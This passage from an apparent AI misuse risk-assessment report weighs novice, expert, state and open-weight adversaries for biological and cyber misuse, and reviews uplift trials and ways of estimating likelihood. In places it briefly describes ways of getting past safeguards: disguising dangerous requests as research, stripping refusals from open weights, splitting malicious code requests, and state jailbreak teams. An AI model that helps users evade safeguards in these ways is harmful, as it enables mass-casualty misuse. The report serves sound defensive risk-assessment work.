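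The case for starting with novices is that many people lack the skill to make a weapon of mass harm, a few of them would like to use one, their lack of skill stops them, and a model can supply that skill.

Many people lack the necessary skill, but they may be too varied a group to plan around. A chemical engineering graduate and someone who dropped out of biology after a year would get stuck at different steps. Testers can partly solve this by recruiting people near the top of the group's skill range. If engineering graduates can't complete a task with the model's help, people with less training probably can't either.

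Anthropic's evidence of intent is that individuals and groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder. It also concedes that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and that casualties have so far been limited. Perhaps few murderers want such weapons, since someone who wants to kill people in one particular place may not want to start a pandemic that could reach their own family. But people choose weapons partly according to what they can get, so they may be more interested in these weapons than their past choices suggest. Anthropic argues that the potential damage justifies action even if attempts are rare. That is reasonable, but the argument now depends on how bad a pandemic would be rather than on how many novices there are.

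The premise that lack of skill is what stops attackers looks weaker. An attacker also needs materials, somewhere to work, money, patience and secrecy, and a chatbot can't supply any of these. Anthropic accepts this kind of reasoning for nuclear weapons, but for biology it believes that AI could remove bottlenecks in knowledge, skill and automation. That view has some merit, because skill can make up for some other shortages. A person who makes fewer mistakes needs fewer attempts, and so less time and money. But if a novice would fail to get the materials anyway, better advice changes very little, so assessors need evidence about that step before they can say how much the model adds to the risk.

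Anthropic also thinks that sufficiently capable models could raise novices to the level of experts. A March 2026 trial described by Zhang supports a weaker version of this claim. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, and a novice may not notice when the model's advice is wrong. Later models may explain things better and catch more of the user's mistakes, but only laboratory trials can show how far that has happened.

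Novices are also the easiest adversaries to stop, so developers have a practical reason to start with them even if some of the premises are doubtful. When a filter blocks a novice's request, the novice may not know enough to rephrase it as believable research.

### Putting experts first

Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It did so partly because those models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to a September 2026 company explanation quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biology requests on the newer ones.

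People who would now put experts first argue that a trained scientist already has most of what an attack requires, so a little help could be enough to complete it. A virologist's training, for example, may cover only part of the project, and a model is most useful to her in the fields she doesn't know. She could also read the literature or ask a colleague, which makes a model less necessary, but a colleague may ask why she wants to know, and a model can save her from bringing in another person.

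This argument also requires models that are good enough to help experts. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Models seem less able to contribute to new research. Experts who tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 thought it could speed up research but couldn't produce truly novel insights, and the low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 suggest that later models still have trouble with this. But an expert who wants to reproduce something known doesn't need novel insights, and faster work could let a small, understaffed team finish a project it would otherwise abandon.

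Another question is whether any experts want to carry out such an attack. In one case in Anthropic's September report, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could help to develop vaccines and treatments as well as make the virus more dangerous. Someone secretly making a weapon would also be unlikely to describe the work in a grant application, which other scientists would read. The case shows that experts ask for help with dangerous research, but it is poor evidence that they intend an attack. The best argument for still planning for malicious experts is that even a few would matter, because each could do much more damage than a novice.

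Experts are also harder to stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter strict enough to catch them will also block many honest scientists. Developers can reduce this problem by vetting organisations and giving approved ones a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a malicious scientist with a respectable employer and a plausible project might pass the checks.

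The case for planning for expert adversaries gets stronger as models improve, and developers can plan for them without dropping novices. But guarding against experts means blocking or vetting a much larger amount of ordinary research, so it makes sense to add them once tests suggest that a model can help with steps that experts find difficult.

### Leaving states out

Developers who don't plan for biological misuse by states can argue that states already have scientists and facilities, that they have strong reasons not to use biological weapons, and that a company's filters wouldn't stop them.

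The claim about scientists is true of some states. Others have money and ambition but few specialists, much like the team in Anthropic's second threshold. Anthropic wrote its March 2025 threshold with state programmes like these in mind. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic admitted it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help them. That is weaker than finding that the model would help, and the tests may have become too easy for it. The current wording doesn't mention state programmes, but it doesn't exclude them, since a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could easily work for a government.

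States also have more to lose than terrorist groups, because they can expect retaliation and a pandemic might kill their own citizens. Even so, several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes, according to the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites. Deterrence may still be keeping these states from ordering an attack. But a state could use a model to improve weapons that it keeps in reserve, and an accident or theft could then release them.

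That leaves the claim that safeguards can't stop a state. A government can pay people to look for jailbreaks full time, try to steal the weights, or train its own model. Anthropic is less pessimistic about this than it used to be. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its public bounty programme. It hoped the system could eventually keep it ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October. However, the company compared its system with several hundred bounty hunters, and a large state team might do better.

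Whether to include states depends largely on how the adversary would get access to the model. For theft, Anthropic considers strong adversaries. At its threshold for novel weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's Security Level 4 and says the exact requirement depends on the strongest plausible adversaries not restrained by a credible safety regime. It mentions users backed by top-tier states only at a higher threshold, for models that can automate the work of large research teams. For cyber misuse, leaving states out would be hard to defend, because the state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 used Claude Code, a commercial product, even though states have their own hackers.

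### Open weights

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban accounts, monitor use and withdraw the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights and people have downloaded them, the developer can do none of these things. Zhang describes such releases as irreversible, because anyone with a copy can modify it, run it privately and pass it on.

An open release lengthens the list of adversaries because developers can no longer rule anyone out for lack of access. The engineers in the wealthy group from the earlier example can start removing the model's refusals on the day of the release, and states don't have to steal the model.

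Novices benefit too. Most of them can't retrain a model, but once one skilled person removes the refusals and uploads the result, anyone can download it. A developer would therefore be wrong to assume that novices will use the official version with its refusals intact. Very large models require expensive hardware, which limits who can run them at home, but people can also rent computers or use a copy that someone else hosts.

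The developer also has to think about adversaries who don't exist yet. With a closed model, it can revise its choice later. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters two months after launch, and it could tighten them again if it found evidence of misuse. A developer that publishes weights has to get the decision right for people who will use the model years later, perhaps with better software tools than exist now. Before an open release, a reasonable test would have both novices and experts use a copy that doesn't refuse requests and is connected to good tools, and would leave some margin for the tools to improve.

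The risk a release adds depends partly on what other developers have already published. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The release added less risk because these rival models were already available, but OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could still add new capabilities relevant to biological risk.

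The research group Epoch AI has estimated that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, an adversary who can wait a year will get an unguarded model about as good as today's best. Safeguards on a closed model would then mainly delay patient adversaries, but still stop impatient ones. The delay has some value if governments and companies use it to improve their defences.

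Supporters of open release argue that it also helps defenders, because more researchers can examine the models and find weaknesses in software. Zhang doubts this will be enough in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw and defenders have to protect against all of them. He cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The argument is even weaker for biological weapons, since Anthropic considers it harder to build robust defences against them than against cyberattacks.

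Developers of open models thus have the most adversaries to consider and only one chance to do so. Yet Zhang found that major developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little or nothing about which adversaries they plan for.

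## How much a model helps different users

Whether a developer should worry most about novices, experts or states depends partly on how much the model helps each of them. Evaluators measure this help, called uplift, by comparing users of the same kind with and without the model. If a novice with a model outscores an expert without one, the model is good at the task, but measuring the novice's uplift requires a comparison with similar novices working without the model.

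### Ratios and percentage points

Evaluators can express the comparison as a ratio (the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it) or as a difference in percentage points. As with the untrained groups and well-funded teams earlier, the two measures can rank users differently. These figures, also invented, add a state programme:

| | Novice | Trained scientist | State programme |
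|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt without the model | 0.1% | 5% | 60% |
| Success per attempt with the model | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Ratio | 10 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Attempts needed for one extra success | 111 | 20 | 33 |

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success the most and the state's the least, but it adds the most percentage points to the scientist's chance and the fewest to the novice's. The last row, which is 1 divided by the difference, is the most useful for estimating harm. In this example, novices would have to make more than five times as many attempts as scientists for the model to add the same number of successful attacks in both groups.

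The ratio of a user's chance of success with the model to their chance without it tends to be higher for users who start near zero, since a programme that already succeeds 60% of the time can't double its chances. The ratio also doesn't show the starting point, because a tenfold rise could take someone from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. A rise from 50% to 80% therefore has an odds ratio of 4, although success is only 1.6 times as frequent. When success is rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the success rates.

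None of these numbers covers everything a user might gain. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that state programmes may get less relative uplift because they can already do so much, but that a modest improvement could still matter a great deal when a state combines it with specialist staff, unpublished data and advanced facilities. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

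CSIS's ladder analogy helps explain why the same model can affect users so differently. A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person with that explanation is still far from having a bomb. A state with engineers and a civilian nuclear industry already has many of the physical rungs but may lack some of the knowledge. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to state which outcome they are testing, what the adversary starts with, which bottleneck the model weakens, and which obstacles remain. Without that information, a percentage could describe a large or small step towards harm.

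### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

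Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though they worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy. Staff told them what result to achieve but not how to achieve it. They had to work out which materials to request, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

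Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

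Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its results are compatible with AI raising completion from 6.6% to about 17%, but hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise like the invented novice's.

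Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had also overestimated the participants, predicting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, considers the internet group's low rate valuable in itself, because people had disagreed about what novices could do without AI and later trials now have a baseline to compare with.

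### What went wrong in the DNA task

One explanation for the result is that a chatbot can't easily pass on tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. In that task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable way to join them. That choice needs no manual skill, so the models should have been good at it.

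Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but many people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

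So both bad advice and poor hands-on skill held people back. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been the more careful workers. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. But it undermines the view that hands-on skill puts a fixed limit on how much models can help novices, especially since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

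### Novices on written and computer tasks

Models help novices much more when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The study came mainly from the company Scale AI and SecureBio. (This Zhang is not the designer of the matrix.)

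Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them normally did one longer computing task, either with or without AI. Participants working without AI again had only the internet. Those working with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

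The fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier is an odds ratio (4.16) from this study. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

Experts scored 22.2% on that test, and the assisted novices also beat experts on two of the other three tests with expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. They might have done much better with the same models and more time, so the study doesn't show that the models gave novices a virologist's expertise, and it can't show whether novices or experts gain more from using them.

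The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while assisted novices scored 25.3%. Many participants were evidently rejecting good answers or asking poor questions. A novice's uplift could therefore grow without any improvement in the model, as people learn to use it better.

AI didn't help on only one task set, a long virology problem. The group with AI averaged 53.4% and the group without it 58.2%. All participants had received the key scientific paper, so they didn't have to find it. The researchers suspect that this is why AI made no difference, though they also report that the instructions were missing a section and that the models refused some requests.

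CSIS mentions a similar study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But larger exercises that ask for a whole attack plan have had less alarming results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Amazon researchers, describes one in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

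The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and changed its filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

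These grades are only opinions about plans that nobody carried out. For the biological plans made with AI, technical specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, and specialists in terrorist operations put it at 25%. The two groups judged different parts of the problem, but a gap that wide is a reason to be careful with either number.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

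Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs a correct plan and must then carry it out. A model raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80%, but the chance of carrying it out stays at 6%. A written test would show a gain of 60 percentage points. In the laboratory, overall success would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The increase is fourfold in both tests, but with 77 people in each laboratory group it would mean about one success against four, too few to distinguish from luck.

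That doesn't fully explain the Active Site result, because the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions are easier for a model to answer because experts write them, using the right vocabulary and including the relevant details. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raised the related problem that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory evidence.

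Novices' trouble spotting wrong answers also does more harm in a laboratory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people using AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer that would lose one mark on a test can waste several days in a laboratory and ruin every later step, as happened to the people who assembled the wrong pieces of DNA.

The people without AI may also do better in a laboratory than a written test would suggest, because they can see that an experiment has failed, watch another video and try again. With unlimited attempts, some will eventually get past a step where a model would have saved them time. In that case the model reduces the number of days needed without increasing the number of successes, which is roughly what happened with growing cells.

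A written test is therefore better evidence about planning, and a laboratory trial about the whole project, but neither reproduces a full attack. The Active Site participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police. But they could work only during their sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A determined adversary might have used the model more fully.

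### People with training

People with some training may gain more from a model than complete novices do. Chan and colleagues argue that someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions than a novice and judge the answers, while an expert would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible, but few trials have given the same tasks to people with different levels of training.

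The best-known early comparison is OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, published in 2024. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. In a RAND exercise from the same period, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the plans made with models from summer 2023 were about as viable as those made without AI. Both trials are now mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones.

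Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has more recent evidence on experts. The company gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Participants | Average critical failures |
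|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet, but no one produced a complete protocol, and the best still had two critical failures. A developer that reported only the uplift on this measure would make the model sound more dangerous than it was, while reporting only the failures would miss how quickly the remaining gap might close.

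In the table, users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 users had four days rather than three to fit in their 16 hours, so a difference of one failure is weak evidence about how the models compare. Even so, comparisons like these come closer to measuring marginal risk than the novice trials do.

Oddly, the model also did about as well without a biologist as with one. If that result holds up with more than five runs, PhD-level training added little to this task, and a novice who let the model work might get a similar document. The biologist's advantage would then come later, in spotting the remaining errors and doing the laboratory work.

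Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model across the whole process of developing a weapon. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Several independently remarked that it "helps most where the user knows least". They were all experts talking about subjects next to their own, so the remark doesn't show that novices would get the most help. One of them suggested that the model may only seem better there because people can't see its mistakes outside their own field.

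Later models still leave some work for a trained person. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show they had the knowledge. An expert could supply a hint that a novice probably couldn't. If this carries over to misuse, current models would help trained people more, at least with work that doesn't follow a published recipe.

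Gupta and colleagues left experts out of Amazon's trial, partly because they argued that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. Comparing experts with other experts would avoid that problem, since both groups would start with the same ability. Their better reason was that the trial was designed to test the threshold in Amazon's policy, which is set for people who aren't experts. Leaving experts out is reasonable for that purpose, but it means the results can't be applied to a threshold like Anthropic's for well-resourced teams.

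### Hackers of different skill

Controlled trials provide less evidence about cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how far AI can take a newcomer in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems, and concludes that AI makes the contests easier to enter. A study of novices alone can't show whether AI helps them more than it helps professional hackers. Some risk researchers instead model cyber uplift by attacker level, using experts' estimates.

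Cyber uplift may follow a different pattern from biology, because the model can carry out much of an attack itself. CSIS cites a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which said that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. If a model working alone could break into a certain kind of system 20% of the time, a novice who started at 0.1% would gain 19.9 percentage points and a professional who started at 15% would gain 5, so the novice would gain more in both absolute and relative terms.

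Professionals may still gain more on hard targets, where the model gets stuck and a person has to work out why. They may also be better at avoiding detection and using what they steal. The banned accounts that Anthropic studied are consistent with skill mattering less than it used to, but they can't replace a trial, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude.

### From the people tested to other adversaries

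A trial can support some conclusions about people it didn't include. If trained biologists fail at a task, less trained people would probably fail at it too in the same conditions. But uplift for one group can't be inferred from uplift for another in this way. In the three-user example, testing only the novice wouldn't reveal that the scientist gained more, and someone who tested only the scientist might wrongly assume that the novice gained even more because the novice had more to learn.

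The Active Site trial is reasonably good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable many unsupervised beginners to build a virus, but it is poor evidence about a doctoral student who already knows how to grow cells and needs advice only on the DNA step. The researchers checked whether participants with more biology experience benefited more and found no clear difference. However, they could check this only for growing cells, and everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

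Groups and insiders also have advantages over lone users. Chan and colleagues note that an organised group can divide the work among people with different skills, so that someone capable acts on the model's advice. Insiders may get past the checks and monitoring that stop other users. A trial doesn't measure either advantage if every participant works alone and without special access.

Evaluators also need to say whether the model had its safeguards on. Active Site removed the filters and Anthropic used a version of its model that doesn't refuse, so both measured what a user could do if the safeguards failed. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used models with safeguards, and 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble with those safeguards. That study is therefore a better guide to the public products of 2025, although safeguards have since changed considerably.

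Even a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't raise the danger by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future fivefold uplift in the same trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Better laboratory work leaves the other obstacles in place, and some outbreaks would come from people or accidents that have nothing to do with novices using AI.

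### How quickly the results age

AI companies released four new frontier models during the eight-week trial run by METR's colleague and Active Site. Participants got access to some of these as they came out, but the result wasn't published until February 2026, when people were already using newer models. METR recommends running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests in between. Cost needn't prevent this, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for one leading biology benchmark. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than paying for them, and METR expects trials with expert teams to be harder still.

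A six-month gap is tolerable only for a closed model, whose safeguards the developer can still tighten if a trial brings bad news.

Findings of no uplift go out of date fastest. The successor to a model that couldn't help with the DNA task in July 2025 may be able to, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this has already happened. Findings of substantial uplift last longer because newer models are unlikely to be less able, though better safeguards can reduce how much help the public gets from them. Estimates of the size of the uplift still need updating, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

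The internet-only comparison group will also become less realistic each year, as fewer real adversaries work without AI. Researchers in all the novice trials described here kept AI away from this group, and Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show automatically. An internet-only group is still useful for measuring the total effect of AI, but not for measuring marginal risk.

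The results that change most slowly concern obstacles that better advice doesn't remove, such as the need for access to materials and a laboratory. Automation could weaken some of the other practical obstacles. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which instructions written by a 2025 OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. An adversary with access to such a robot would need less manual skill than the Active Site participants did, so a developer reusing that trial's results should check what equipment it assumes the adversary has.

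## What “likelihood” can mean in a misuse assessment

An uplift trial measures how well people do at a task the organisers have asked them to attempt. It can't show how many people would attempt an attack on their own, or how many of those would use the model. Assessors try to account for this by estimating likelihood, but they use the word for several different events, whose probabilities can differ widely.

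### The steps from wanting to succeeding

Before someone causes harm with a particular model, five things have to happen. The person has to want to cause the harm, try to do it, choose this model for help, get past its safeguards, and succeed. The chance of all five is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm using this model) = P(wants) × P(tries | wants) × P(chooses model | tries) × P(gets past safeguards | chooses model) × P(succeeds | gets past safeguards)

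The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability applies only to people who have already taken all the earlier steps. Suppose a developer is worried about one kind of biological attack, over one year, in a country with ten million adults. With invented figures, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Probability | People left | Effect of the model's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cause the harm | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | small, though a model could suggest the idea |
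| Tries | 5% | 5 | depends on how hard the attack seems |
| Chooses this model | 40% | 2 | depends on how the model compares with other tools |
| Gets past its safeguards | 25% | 0.5 | could go either way |
| Succeeds | 2% | 0.01 | direct |

The result is 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If someone asked the developer for "the likelihood", it could correctly answer 5%, 25%, 2% or 1% a year, depending on which event was meant.

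Only part of that 0.01 is marginal risk, because some of these people would have succeeded with other tools. Suppose an attempt without the model succeeds 1% of the time. If the model didn't exist, five attempts a year would lead to 0.05 successful attacks. Once it exists, the 0.5 attempts that get its help succeed 2% of the time, while the other 4.5 use other tools and still succeed 1% of the time. The total is 0.055, so the model adds 0.005 attacks a year, half of the 0.01 calculated from the chain alone.

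Capability most directly affects the last step, which uplift trials measure. Capability's effect on safeguards is harder to predict. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request, but it may also be able to act on less explicit instructions. NIST warns that an attacker can ask separately for pieces of code that are malicious only in combination.

Researchers group the steps in different ways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula from a paper by Wisakanto and colleagues. The formula multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if they do. The second term covers everything from wanting the harm to getting past the safeguards, so two assessors could agree on its value for different reasons.

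Murray's team, from the research organisation SaferAI, prefers to count successful attacks. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of adversaries, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Counting works better for common events. If criminals launch thousands of similar attacks every year, at least one is almost certain to succeed with or without the model, so an assessor has to look at the number of successes to see what difference the model makes.

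### Four likelihoods in NIST AI 800-1

NIST's guidelines use "likelihood" for at least four events. Practice 1.3 calls for "the likelihood of harm occurring", which covers the whole chain of events leading to harm. Appendix D, on chemical and biological risk, restates this as the likelihood of "successful misuse". That could mean the same thing, or the chance of success once someone has decided to misuse the model.

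Appendix D then gives three factors for ranking scenarios:

- the severity of the harm if the adversary succeeds;
- the counterfactual effect, meaning how much risk the model adds to what the adversary could already do;
- the likelihood that models will develop capabilities that let adversaries overcome particular barriers within the period of the assessment.

The likelihood in this list is a forecast about technology, so it could be 90% even for an attack that nobody wants to carry out. NIST expects it to differ from barrier to barrier, since a model can more easily help someone develop a laboratory protocol than acquire specialised equipment.

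The remaining event is an attempt. The "likelihood of misuse attempts" is the part of the work for which NIST looks to government agencies.

This arrangement is defensible because the ranking only decides which scenarios to study in detail, and a developer can start with what it knows. The agencies can later add what they know about adversaries. But the ranking may eliminate a scenario before anyone has asked how many people would try it. A crude chemical attack might score low on all three factors because each attack kills few people and the model helps only slightly. If enough people attempt it, the model could still cause more deaths that way than through a spectacular attack that nobody attempts.

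A developer with no government partner might also stop after the ranking and publish the result as its estimate of likelihood. Readers would probably take the estimate to be the chance of an attack, although it is a prediction about the model.

NIST's cyber appendix handles the problem better. It acknowledges that estimating the likelihood of each attack may be too difficult, and suggests starting from the annual harm a type of attack already causes. The developer then estimates how much the model would increase that harm by letting each attacker make more attempts, raising the success rate, or bringing in more attackers. For example, if a model takes over a task that uses 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can make up to 25% more attempts (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). NIST warns that the harm might grow by less, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or by more, because attacks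 that take less time may appeal to more people. For rare, very damaging cyberattacks, the appendix returns to multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood.

### Singer's formula

Judging means and motives separately is older than AI. Defence analysts often say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment*, an Imperial College London blog post, traces the idea to its apparent source, a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's version was "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". By capability he meant a rival state's military strength, which corresponds to an adversary's capacity in this report, not to an AI model's capabilities.

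Singer was writing about disarmament during the Cold War. Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat disappears if either falls to zero. He concluded that states should transfer their weapons to the United Nations, which would have removed the capability. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead ended when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared.

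The formula works best for a single known rival. A government can count a rival's missiles and study its leaders' speeches. It may misread both, and Singer allows for this by calling everything an estimate or a perception. An AI developer faces millions of users it knows little about. It can multiply the share of people who have the means by the share who have the motive, but the product equals the share who have both only if means and motive are unrelated.

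Suppose that in a population of a million, 1% have the skills for an attack and 0.1% want to carry one out. If these were independent, ten people would have both the skills and the motive. But skilled people may be less likely to want to attack, perhaps because they have careers to lose, so the true number might be two. If a new model then gives the skills to a tenth of the people who have only the motive, about 100 more people will have both. The total grows about elevenfold if it started at ten and about fiftyfold if it started at two.

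Multiplying two fixed numbers also leaves out any effect one has on the other. In Singer's field, for example, a state that sees its neighbour arming may become more hostile. International relations scholars later tried to model how both terms change. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, describes a long tradition of equations for the growth of military capability. He also describes newer models of how relations between states shift between friendship and hostility, whose designers treat those relations as intent. For AI misuse, the equivalent question is whether a more capable model makes people more willing to attempt an attack.

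### The PPOu framework

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) take a more practical approach, based on what evidence assessors can collect. Assessors choose an AI system and a malicious use that worries them, then study that pair in the three stages PPOu stands for: plausibility, performance and observed use.

**Plausibility** is whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. Testers usually find out by red-teaming. They don't need to produce the harm itself, because success at something close to it may be enough. For example, a system that can design new harmless chemicals can plausibly design dangerous ones too. Testers can assess plausibility before release, but a positive result is very weak evidence of likelihood, because people never do most of the harmful things they could do.

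If a model really can't help with an attack, nobody will succeed because of it. But a negative test result doesn't prove that the model can't help, because testers may have missed the right prompt or tool. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. They suggest a safety margin, so that a system that falls only slightly short still counts as plausible.

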